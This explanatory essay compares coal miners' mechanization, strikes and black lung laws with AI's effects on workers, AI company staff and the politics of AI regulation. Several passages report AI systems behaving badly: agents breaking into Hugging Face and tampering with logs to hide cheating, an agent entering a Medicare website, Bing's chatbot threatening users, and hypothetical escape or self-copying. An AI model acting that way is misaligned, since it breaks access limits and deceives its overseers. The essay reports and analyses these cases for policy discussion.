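The agreement ended a strike that showed how much coal miners could disrupt. With 370,000 miners on strike, the country had only about two weeks' supply of soft coal left, according to Time's *Power of Persuasion*, and President Truman invoked the Taft-Hartley Act. The owners settled in early March. They raised pay by 70 cents a day and their payments to the union's welfare and retirement fund from 20 to 30 cents per ton of coal mined, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Settlement of Strike*.

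David (2024) explains in *Mechanization Agreement* that the union promised the large coal companies not to resist mechanization, in exchange for a share of the proceeds. John L. Lewis, the union's president, saw that coal was losing customers to oil. He preferred a small, well-paid workforce to a large, poorly paid one, and he accepted that mines too small to afford machines would close. Daily pay rose from $14.75 in 1950 to $24.25 in 1958, according to Dissent's *The Breakdown of Labor's Social Contract*.

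Miners who lost their jobs got much less. Tanner (1993), in *The United Mine Workers Journal*, writes that they got no retraining. In 1954 the welfare fund also stopped paying cash benefits to about 30,000 disabled miners and 34,000 widows and children.

The table's employment figures come from MSHA's *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*, and its union membership figures up to 1980 come from Tanner. The other figures come from the *Annual Coal Report 2023* (2024) by EIA, the federal energy statistics agency.

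| | 1950 | 1969 | 1980 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People employed in coal mining | 483,239 | 133,302 | 253,007 | 62,246 (2025) |
| United Mine Workers members | 506,500 | 152,600 (1970) | 151,700 | 7,599 employees at union mines (2023) |
| Tons mined per hour of work | 0.76 | 2.41 | 1.93 | 5.66 (2023) |
| Coal mined, millions of tons | 560 | 571 | 830 | 578 (2023) |

The union figures are not fully comparable. The 1950 total exceeds the number of miners, so it must include people who weren't working in coal mines. The 2023 figure covers mines with any union but leaves out retired members and, according to the National Mining Association's *EIA Coal Mine Operator Employment by State, Region and Method of Mining* (2024), contract workers. By the 2023 count, union mines employed about 17 percent of the workforce.

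Coal mining employment was lower in 1969 than in any earlier year in MSHA's records, which begin in 1900. The industry had lost 350,000 jobs since 1950, 83 percent of its net loss between 1950 and 2025. The much larger workforce of the early 1950s had won only the narrow law of 1952.

Mechanization may have helped the remaining miners in two ways. An hour of work produced about three times as much coal in 1969 as in 1950, so each striking miner withheld about three times as much. The machines also gave miners a new grievance because, according to Jacobin, they raised much more dust than older methods. Smith argues in *Digging Our Own Graves* that the pact between the union and the large companies caused unemployment and black lung, but also provoked the revolt that reformed the union.

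The miners' success in 1969 shows that a workforce can lose nearly three-quarters of its members and still win a strong law if production depends on those who are left. It doesn't show that losing jobs made a strong law more likely, because the miners also had support from presidents of both parties, and a recent disaster had been shown on television.

### Machines and the other causes of the union's decline

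Between 1950 and 1969, coal output per hour tripled while total output hardly changed, so higher productivity arithmetically accounts for nearly all the lost jobs. Rejecting the machines might not have saved those jobs, though. Railroads and homeowners were already switching from coal to oil and gas, and without the machines, coal would have been more expensive and lost customers faster.

In the 1970s, the United Mine Workers had problems other than automation. Mining employment nearly doubled between 1969 and 1980, and output per hour fell. If automation had been the union's only problem, it should have grown, but it had slightly fewer members in 1980 than in 1970 because the new jobs were going to people outside the union. According to Tanner, its members produced 70 percent of the country's coal in 1974 and 44 percent in 1981.

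Many of those jobs were in the West. Mines west of the Mississippi produced 6 percent of American coal in 1969, 30 percent in 1980 and 58 percent in 2023. Most western coal lies near the surface, where huge machines can dig it. In 2023 an hour of work produced 18 tons at a western surface mine and a little over 3 tons at an eastern underground mine. Wyoming's mines produced 41 percent of the nation's coal with 4,722 employees, fewer than a tenth of whom worked at union mines.

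Company resistance mattered in the East too. Tanner describes small nonunion mines in Kentucky and Tennessee that underbid union mines in the 1950s because they paid lower wages and nothing to the welfare fund. The payment to the fund on each ton, the union's reward for accepting machines, gave nonunion companies an advantage. In 2023, only 229 of about 8,800 mine employees in southern West Virginia, where the black lung strike began, worked at union mines. Coal there still comes mostly from underground, so the move to western surface mines can't explain why those jobs are nonunion.

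Cheap natural gas then shrank the whole industry. American coal consumption fell 64 percent between 2007 and 2024, largely because power companies retired old coal plants and burned more gas, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Coal Industry Trends* (2025). Automation explains most of the fall in the number of miners up to 1969, but much less of the union's later loss of control over the coal supply.

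### Coal, oil and the power to stop the economy

The political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues in *Carbon Democracy* (2011) that coal miners helped to create mass democracy because they could cut off a country's energy. By the late nineteenth century, industrial cities depended on coal that moved along a few fixed routes, from the mine to the railroad and then to a factory or port. A small number of workers at any of those points could stop the supply. Miners also worked underground in small groups that managers could seldom watch, and got used to making their own decisions. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners struck about three times as often as the average worker in a major industry. Mitchell thinks the threat of losing coal helped workers in Europe and North America win the vote, legal unions and social insurance.

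Oil weakened that threat. It comes out of the ground under its own pressure or with pumps, so it needs fewer workers, and they work on the surface under supervision. Pipelines and tankers replace railroad crews. If a strike closes one port, a tanker can sail to another. Mitchell argues that American planners encouraged western Europe to switch to oil after the Second World War partly to reduce the power of its coal miners.

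His argument explains the miners' leverage better than it explains democracy. Imperial Germany and tsarist Russia both had large coal industries without becoming democracies as a result. Oil workers have sometimes had great power too. In 1978, a strike in Iran's oil fields helped bring down the shah.

The history of American coal strikes supports the narrower claim about leverage. In 1950 a national strike nearly emptied the country's coal stocks in a month. Union miners struck for 111 days in the winter of 1977–78, but most of the predicted shortages never came, because power companies had stockpiles and nonunion mines kept working. Time's *The Vanishing Strike* describes a later walkout by 9,200 miners as "a far cry" from the strike of 1950. The miners' leverage depended on how easily customers could get energy elsewhere, and automation was only one reason this became easier.

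### Gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse

Some AI researchers fear that AI will weaken the political power of workers in general, as oil weakened that of coal miners. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. They observe that economies and governments serve people fairly well at present, for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also depend on human work, so they can't neglect people for long without failing.

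AI could remove the second reason and weaken the first. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI gains on its competitors, which then have to do the same. Workers lose wages, and so lose influence as customers. Strikes lose their force if AI can do the strikers' jobs. A government that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less to fear from unhappy citizens. Companies can also spend their growing profits on lobbying against laws that would slow automation. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could become irreversible even while the economy grows and people feel prosperous, and say nobody has a plausible plan to stop it.

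Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call a similar problem "the intelligence curse" in their 2025 essay series of that name. They take the name from the resource curse, the tendency of some oil-rich states to neglect their people. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a financial reason to educate them and keep them healthy, which a government funded by oil lacks. Drago and Laine expect AI to give every government and large company a source of income similar to oil. The change could be large, since individual income taxes and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of US federal revenue.

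The miners' welfare fund is a small example of the problem. Its income depended on tons of coal, not on the number of miners, so it could grow while members lost their jobs. The fund cut benefits to disabled miners in the 1950s, yet by the end of 1961 it held almost $100 million, according to Tanner. Much of the money sat in accounts that paid no interest at a bank the union controlled. Miners the fund had neglected sued in 1969, and a court later ordered the union and the bank to pay it $11.5 million.

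The strength of the argument depends partly on the evidence about oil. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil exporters tended to be less democratic than otherwise similar countries. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil or minerals to make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one. So a government that no longer needs its citizens' labor may still serve them if they can already vote it out.

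The predictions also depend on how completely AI replaces people. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left others to people, including running the machines. A continuous mining machine stood idle when its operator went on strike, whereas an AI agent might do the operator's job too. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, points out that these scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stays bad at some essential work, the people who do that work could gain power, as the remaining miners did in 1969.

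### People without jobs still have votes

A worker who loses a job keeps the right to vote, and may have more time and reason to use it. Retired Americans can't strike, but politicians rarely dare to cut their pensions. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Campbell showed that Social Security itself helped turn older people into one of the country's most active voting groups. It gave them an income that left them free to take part in politics, and a benefit to defend.

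Disabled and retired miners were effective for similar reasons. Jacobin's *Coal Miners' Struggle Against Black Lung Is a Climate Justice Issue* (2020) recounts that Carl Michelbacher, a 59-year-old miner with black lung and five children under 18, told a Senate subcommittee in 1969, "I am just one of the lucky ones." He meant that he was collecting both workers' compensation and Social Security, which few others managed to do. He made this point better than a healthy miner could have.

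Retirees still give the United Mine Workers influence beyond its few working members. In December 2019, Congress guaranteed pensions and health care for more than 100,000 miners and family members (Brown, 2020, *A battle victory for coal unions facing an energy war*). In March 2026, the union's leaders and the National Black Lung Association were still pressing a senator for better enforcement of mine health rules (Still, 2026, *UMWA, Black Lung Association members meet with Warner*).

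However, these campaigns have done better on benefits than on prevention, as the black lung movement did before them. People displaced by AI might likewise find it much easier to win a government income than a say in how companies build AI.

The miners also lived near each other, and many already knew how to run a union local. People displaced by AI may lack these advantages. Without them, long unemployment can make people withdraw. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only large factory had closed. Residents had far more free time, but they borrowed about half as many library books as before and took less part in political organizations.

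### How automation changes votes and unions

Automation affects politics through job loss, but it may also change how people vote when they fear losing their jobs or their work has lost status. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated each person's exposure to industrial robots from the jobs that people of the same age, sex and education had held before robots spread. This let them include people who had already lost such jobs. Greater exposure made people more likely to vote for the radical right.

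Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen (2018) found a similar pattern in the United States. Even after allowing for competition from imports, they found that support for Donald Trump in 2016 was higher in areas where companies had installed more robots. They calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin if exposure to robots had not risen in the preceding years. All three states were so close that many other small changes would also have reversed the result.

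Fear may mobilize people more than poverty does. Thomas Kurer (2020) followed individual workers in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and concluded that a sense of falling behind others, rather than actually becoming poor, drove support for right-wing populists. AI could therefore affect elections well before it causes mass unemployment.

These voters have not generally demanded rules on the technology, and the parties they turned to campaigned mainly on immigration and trade. In a survey experiment for *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), Baobao Zhang told some Americans about forecasts of job losses from automation. They became more pessimistic about jobs, but their views on policy hardly changed. Stefan Thewissen and David Rueda (2019) found that Europeans in jobs at greater risk of automation were more likely to favor redistribution, which is a demand for income rather than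 control over machines. AI may be different because many people already blame it by name, but organizers would have to turn that anger into support for particular rules.

Automation also weakens unions, mainly by moving jobs to less unionized industries. In *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (2025), Paolo Agnolin and colleagues found that union membership fell more in western European regions with greater exposure to robots. Employment shifted from manufacturing, where unions were strong, to services, where they were weak, but workers in the affected factories did not leave their unions at unusual rates. If this shift is the main cause, unions could offset some of the loss by organizing service workers, though the coal union failed to do the equivalent in the West.

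All of these studies concern robots or older software, which mostly replaced routine work. AI threatens educated office workers, who tend to vote more and have better access to politicians and journalists than factory workers do. They could be a more effective constituency, but outside the public sector, few belong to unions.

### AI and employment

Evidence that AI has already displaced many workers is mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll records. It found that since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by about 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs. Higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom in technology may explain part of the fall, although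 the pattern also appeared outside technology companies.

Other research from 2025 found much smaller effects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had made almost no difference to earnings or hours up to 2024. The Budget Lab at Yale concluded in October 2025 that the mix of American jobs was not changing unusually fast. These findings are compatible with the payroll study, because a sharp fall in hiring for one age group can have little effect on the average for all workers. All of this evidence predates much more capable AI agents, so it is a poor guide to the effects of current models.

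If AI mainly reduces hiring, it may produce a weak constituency. The miners who lost jobs in the 1950s had worked together and could see which machines had replaced them. A graduate who can't find a job has no former coworkers to organize with and can't be sure that AI is the reason. Young people are also less likely to vote or belong to a union. Their parents might campaign for them, as bereaved parents did over chatbots.

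### AI company staff

The engineers and researchers who build frontier AI work closest to its hazards. Like miners, they often notice a danger before any inspector does. But they are highly paid, unlike miners, and an accident would not necessarily hurt them first.

Tech employees have shown that they can force a company to change course. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025, when no comparable protest was under way. A union contract containing the promise would have given employees a way to enforce it.

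OpenAI's employees gave the clearest display of structural power in November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. The board could not run the company without its employees. But they used their power to restore an executive whom the board had accused of not being candid with it. Many also had a financial interest in the outcome, because a planned sale of employees' shares depended on the company's value.

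Staff efforts to win safety rules have involved far fewer people. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop punishing criticism about risks and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and outside experts. OpenAI had required departing employees to agree not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing their shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who organized the letter, had refused to sign such an agreement and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After journalists revealed the agreements that May, OpenAI stopped enforcing them.

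In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047, but he vetoed it. They had offered an expert opinion without threatening to stop work, whereas West Virginia's coal miners stayed on strike in 1969 until the governor signed their black lung bill.

Employees who resign attract attention but give up their leverage inside the company. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and the criticism was credible because he had led a safety team there. But after leaving, he could no longer refuse to work on an unsafe model or see what the company did next. Jacob Coxon gave up the same leverage when he left Anthropic in September 2026. If the most worried people leave one at a time, the remaining staff will be less likely to object.

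Even a few whistleblowers can help, because regulators often need information more than pressure. In July 2024, OpenAI employees complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting to the government. A single engineer with access to the records could have revealed this summer's agent breaches earlier. Laws such as SB 53 protect only some potential whistleblowers.

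AI now does a growing share of the work at these companies, including much of the programming. As that share rises, employees who threaten to resign will have less leverage, and fewer people will see what the companies' models do. Suppose each employee who knows of a hidden danger has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 63 percent if 100 employees know, but under 10 percent if only 10 do.

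A small team that directs thousands of AI agents might, however, be harder to replace than a large department, just as each striking miner withheld more coal in 1969 than in 1950. Its power would last only as long as the agents needed human direction, so staff who want binding rules have more leverage now than they are likely to have later. They could use it to demand that companies open their records to outside inspectors, whose access would still be useful after most of the staff had gone.

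## Whether to count on an AI disaster to bring good rules

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told NDTV that the head of one AI company had privately described a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl as the best case, "because that would get governments to regulate". According to Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, the executive didn't expect governments to step in without such a disaster. Other people who work on AI risk think governments could act before a disaster, or doubt that one would produce good rules.

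### The case that legislatures need a shock

Senator Mark Warner has said Congress never acts until it has a "holy heck moment". One reason may be that members try to "punt" on subjects they find too complicated, as he says in Big Technology's *Senator Mark Warner on AI's Risks*. They also have little to gain by acting early, because a rule that prevents a disaster costs companies money and gives voters no visible benefit. The essay *Warning shots for AI existential risk* adds that many people want more evidence partly because AI's harms so far are much smaller than the predicted ones.

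Recent history gives this view some support. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, observes that the two parties now cooperate mostly in crises, and cites three large laws that followed the pandemic and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. The clearest example is the 2022 gun safety law, which Congress passed a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas. But many earlier school shootings had not led to such a law. The other two laws mainly funded infrastructure and semiconductors, and Congress finds it easier to spend money than to impose duties on an industry.

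Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make a similar case about global rules in the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*. The laws that California and the European Union passed without a disaster don't refute their case, because it is about international agreement. They also conclude that crises often produce some kind of governance but have not reliably produced good governance.

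The paper compares three crises. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter banking rules in many countries. Banks were failing in all the major economies at once, experts understood why, and central banks already had the authority to respond. The WannaCry attack of 2017, in which malicious software locked more than 200,000 computers in a day, led Britain to reorganize its response to cyberattacks but produced very little international governance. COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet governments argued over its origin and competed for vaccines. Chatham House infers that a crisis is most likely to bring lasting rules when it harms all the major powers equally, has an undisputed cause, and is the responsibility of existing institutions that people trust.

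Three cases are too few to establish such a list, but the comparison is discouraging for AI. If an AI system caused a disaster in one country, its government might well suspect a rival's model or hackers. The United States and China could then spend the period of greatest public attention blaming each other.

### The case that a disaster is unnecessary

David Krueger, an AI researcher, argues in *Warning Shots: A Theory* (2026) that a disaster is not necessary. He has seen concern about AI grow for more than 15 years, and grow very quickly since the start of 2026. He thinks most people who do nothing are inattentive or misinformed, and that campaigners can change this without a disaster.

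The events of September 2026 partly support his view. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) describes lawmakers "jolted awake" by the warnings of a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic. Within a week, members of both parties were promoting AI bills. A Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) found that 91 percent of Americans wanted the country to establish safety guardrails for AI.

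But none of the federal bills had become law by early December. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that a Republican objection stopped one of Warner's bills in the Senate. Even a 91 percent majority can fail to get a law passed if few of those people would change their vote over the issue. There is more evidence for Krueger's argument as an explanation of how people become worried than of how their worry leads to laws.

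Krueger also thinks job losses could create the political will to restrain AI. Warner predicted in April 2026 that unemployment among recent college graduates would reach 30 percent within two years, which would surely become a major political issue. Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, expects the losses to build too gradually for any one month to cause alarm. He adds that when governments respond, they will consult unions and employers, who may have little interest in catastrophic risk. Leicht's doubt seems justified, because voters whose jobs were exposed to industrial robots didn't generally demand rules on robots.

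Krueger argues that industrial accidents are the wrong comparison for AI. Members of Congress could wait for a coal mine explosion before acting because it wouldn't kill them. An AI catastrophe could kill politicians along with everyone else, and Krueger expects them to treat the danger like a possible war once they understand this. He compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognized before anyone had detonated one.

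The comparison supports his claim that leaders can take an unprecedented danger seriously, but it gives less reason to expect that they will then act to limit it. After Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that a nuclear bomb might be possible, the United States eventually built one, partly for fear that Germany would do so first. The United States and the Soviet Union both proposed nuclear disarmament in 1946, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but they couldn't agree on whether inspections or disarmament should come first. They didn't sign a treaty limiting nuclear tests until 1963. A politician who fears both AI and China may likewise conclude that the safest course is to build the most powerful AI first.

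### Near misses and moving goalposts

The 1963 nuclear test ban followed the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, but Leicht doubts that near misses in AI will have much effect. His examples include a laboratory test that catches an unreliable model before release, and an AI agent that tries to order a pathogen from a seller who becomes suspicious in time. He thinks few such events will make the national news.

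He also suspects that safety measures could prevent the smaller disasters but not the large ones. If safeguards defeat ordinary criminals, the first to get past them may be a well-funded group planning something much worse. Mining was different because everyday accidents gave the government a long record of deaths to study, even when no major explosion had happened recently.

Leicht's claim about near misses is too strong. The OpenAI breaches of 2026 injured nobody, yet they led to a Senate hearing and a promise of legislation in Australia. Three Mile Island led to binding rules, but a regulator already had the power to write them. AI has few regulators with comparable powers, so binding rules after a near miss usually depend on persuading a legislature.

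The essayist Gwern argues that a warning shot, by definition, comes before anything terrible has happened, so people who don't want to worry can always treat it as a minor fault. Gwern calls the definition "viciously circular" because it amounts to a promise to be convinced by whatever proves convincing. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened several users. Microsoft adjusted the chatbot, and many people remember the episode as a joke. When nothing bad follows, an incident can even make people more confident that the technology is safe.

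In April 2026, Warner called the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into highly secure computer systems a "holy heck moment," as Semafor reported in *Sen. Warner says job disruptions from AI are a 'hair on fire' moment* (2026). Five months later, Congress had passed no law in response, and Warner was saying that it never acts until it has such a moment. He may have meant a moment that alarms the rest of Congress too, but nobody can identify that kind of moment until Congress has acted.

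One remedy is to decide beforehand which incidents will require a response. A government could announce, for example, that an independent investigation will start automatically if a model copies itself outside its developer's control. Chatham House proposes "red lines" of this sort, which would trigger agreed procedures when crossed. Companies could still dispute whether a particular incident qualified, as the argument over California's reporting rule showed, but they would find it harder to call the incident unimportant.

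### When nobody connects the harm with AI

People may also fail to notice that AI was involved. Leicht points out that an attack by hackers who used AI could look like the work of unusually skilled hackers. Investigators might discover the model's role only after the public had lost interest in the power cuts and ransom demands. Politicians would probably respond by tightening security at hospitals and power grids, which would help but would put no duty on the company whose model the attackers had used.

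The harm from a disaster can be clear well before it is clear who caused it. The WannaCry cyberattack disrupted British hospitals and cost the National Health Service £92 million. Journalists could report canceled appointments and diverted ambulances, but they knew little about who was responsible, and governments formally blamed a group linked to North Korea only months later. A pathogen designed with AI could be even harder to trace, as the dispute over the origin of COVID-19 suggests.

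After a coal mine explosion, it was clear where it had happened and which company owned the property, and the company could usually say who had been underground. Black lung is a closer parallel for this kind of AI harm, because companies could blame the disease on something else. Uncertainty about the cause long delayed action by Congress, but the law it eventually passed shows that investigators and an organized group can overcome such uncertainty.

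Even a disaster that people correctly blame on AI may lead to rules about the wrong problem. Leicht reasons that AI companies work hardest to prevent the gravest harms, so a more ordinary harm is likely to happen first. For example, if a fake video of a senior official caused a stock market panic, legislators would write rules about fake videos. Leicht fears that they would also settle into fixed positions on AI, making it harder for a later, more relevant disaster to change their minds.

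The history of mine safety suggests that a government can get more than one chance to respond to disasters. Congress strengthened its first coal mine inspection law step by step over almost three decades as disasters continued. The basic dangers of mining stayed much the same during that time, but AI models change substantially every few months, so a law about last year's accident may be out of date before legislators can improve it.

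### What the Iraq war suggests about shocks

Some people who work on AI risk draw a different warning from the attacks of September 11, 2001. In the late 1990s, the think tank Project for the New American Century campaigned to remove Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein. Some of its supporters, including Donald Rumsfeld, later joined George W. Bush's administration, but they were one of several factions there. Bush had campaigned for a "humble" foreign policy and against using American troops to rebuild other countries.

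Iraq had no role in the September 11 attacks, but they seemed to confirm the faction's general view that hostile governments were dangerous and that the United States should use its power against them. Vice President Dick Cheney feared that terrorists would next use biological or nuclear weapons, and the administration wrongly claimed that Iraq had stocks of banned weapons. In October 2002 large majorities in Congress authorized an invasion, which began the following March.

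A shock can therefore strengthen people whose plan does nothing about its cause. After an AI disaster, the influential faction might want strict limits on AI, but it might equally want the government to control the most powerful models itself, or to build them faster than China. The Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 frightened Americans into spending far more on science and rockets.

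This process can also have good results. The black lung campaign, for example, gained from public anger about the Farmington explosion. The important difference is that the medical evidence about dust was largely right, whereas the intelligence about Iraq's weapons was wrong. Advocates of AI rules can't assume that the public will check their claims carefully during an emergency, so they need to get their proposals criticized beforehand.

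The analogy with the invasion of Iraq has limits. A president has much more freedom to start a war than to impose rules on domestic companies, and Saddam Hussein had no lobby in Congress comparable to the AI industry's. A mistaken AI law would also be far easier to reverse than an invasion.

### When there may be no second chance

The most serious objection to waiting for a disaster is that the first one could kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement, *Will there be warning shots?*, argues that a superintelligence capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that gave people time to stop it, so any warning shot would have to come from a much less capable system.

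The supplement adds that people might then learn the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could argue that the real danger was bad people, and that the companies needed to hurry to build an AI that could defend against pandemics.

Others expect clearer warnings, because AI systems can be brilliant at some tasks and foolish at others, so one might try to escape human control long before it could succeed. The agents that broke into Hugging Face give this view some support, because they interfered with logs to hide their cheating and investigators still found out. But some responses to the 2026 breaches fit Yudkowsky and Soares's worry. After an agent entered a Medicare website, one of the Australian government's first steps was to review its outdated computer systems. Such a review would do nothing to make a more capable agent less willing to break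 in.

Congress could pass a weak mine safety law, see more miners die and try again, because no coal mine explosion could have ended the country. Making policy this way was terrible for the miners, but it was possible. With AI, waiting for a disaster works only if the disaster leaves people able to respond, they recognize AI's role in time, they identify the right problem, and they adopt a strong rule. If each of these had a 70 percent chance, given that the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be about 24 percent. Nobody knows the real figures, but the chance of all four can be low even when each is fairly likely.

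People who think catastrophic AI is unlikely or many years away will put less weight on this argument, and they may reasonably worry that early rules would do more harm than good. But they would then be opposing early rules because they think the risk doesn't yet justify them, which is different from relying on a disaster to produce good ones.

### Draft laws

Preparation is useful whether or not a disaster is necessary, because legislators need a proposal however a policy window opens.

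gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a series on how advocates could influence lawmaking after an AI crisis, argues that Congress builds crisis laws almost entirely from proposals that already exist. In March 2020 a commission on cybersecurity published more than 80 recommendations. That December, the public learned that hackers had got into many government agencies through software made by a company called SolarWinds. In 2022 Congress drew on the commission's work for a law that requires companies running critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks.

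gabsherm's other examples show that a ready proposal need not be a good one. The PATRIOT Act of 2001 used surveillance proposals that officials had failed to get adopted before September 11, and many critics think it went too far. Congress did make some of its surveillance powers expire after four years unless it renewed them. Emergency AI powers could have similar expiry dates. Chatham House recommends that governments define in advance what would trigger such powers and make their use subject to the courts.

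A draft also has to suit a disaster nobody can predict. Chatham House suggests modular agreements, with a fixed core and parts that governments can add or leave out. The core of an AI law might let officials demand a company's records and suspend a dangerous model, with separate provisions for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Drafting early has worked for an environmental treaty. American officials had a complete draft for phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that warm the climate, years before governments were ready to accept one in 2016.

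### Incident investigation

A government that wants to know quickly whether AI caused a disaster needs investigators, the right to see companies' records, and a rule that companies must keep them. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* points out that no international body coordinates responses to AI incidents, and that countries have no common way to report them. The United States lost some of its investigative capacity in January 2025, when the Trump administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks. At the time, they were examining Chinese intrusions into American phone companies.

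Warner's Secure AI Development Act would start to fill the gap. In a July speech, published as *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026), he said it would require secure testing of the most advanced models and create a voluntary system for reporting incidents, modeled on aviation. Pilots who voluntarily report their mistakes get some protection from penalties, so investigators learn of dangers they would otherwise miss. But aviation also has compulsory investigations of serious accidents. A voluntary system alone would let AI companies withhold the incidents that embarrassed them most.

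Chatham House also wants several countries to investigate together, because people are less likely to dismiss a joint finding as one government's propaganda. Its most practical suggestion is to start with allies that already share intelligence. Those allies might convince their own citizens, but they would be unlikely to convince China if they blamed a Chinese model.

### Coalitions and a commission

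Since nobody knows which AI harm will get the public's attention first, Leicht advises people who worry about frontier AI to ally with unions, AI ethics researchers and other groups they have neglected. If the first shock concerned jobs or fake videos, politicians would turn to those groups, who could explain how the problem related to more dangerous models. The allies would want help with their own causes in return, and would have little reason to trust people who contacted them only after a disaster.

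Advocates also need to know the congressional staff who will draft a bill, since members of Congress often rely on their staff before they consult outside experts, as gabsherm notes. AI companies have a large advantage here, with more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists working on AI by gabsherm's count.

*A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes bringing many of these people together in a commission of legislators, former officials, companies, public interest groups and independent experts. The commission would deliver its first report within six months to give the new Congress proposals to consider. Zoë Baird formerly ran the Markle Foundation, whose task force on security and information sharing began work in 2002. The official commission on the September 11 attacks later adopted many of the task force's recommendations.

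Baird's other precedent, a commission set up after the Cold War, is less encouraging. Years before September 11, it recommended that American intelligence agencies pay more attention to terrorism, but the agencies still failed to prevent the attacks. A commission can also give legislators an excuse to delay. In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI development and safeguards, but ABC News reports that there was little follow-up. Baird wants Congress to require government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside AI companies right away, without waiting for an AI commission's report.
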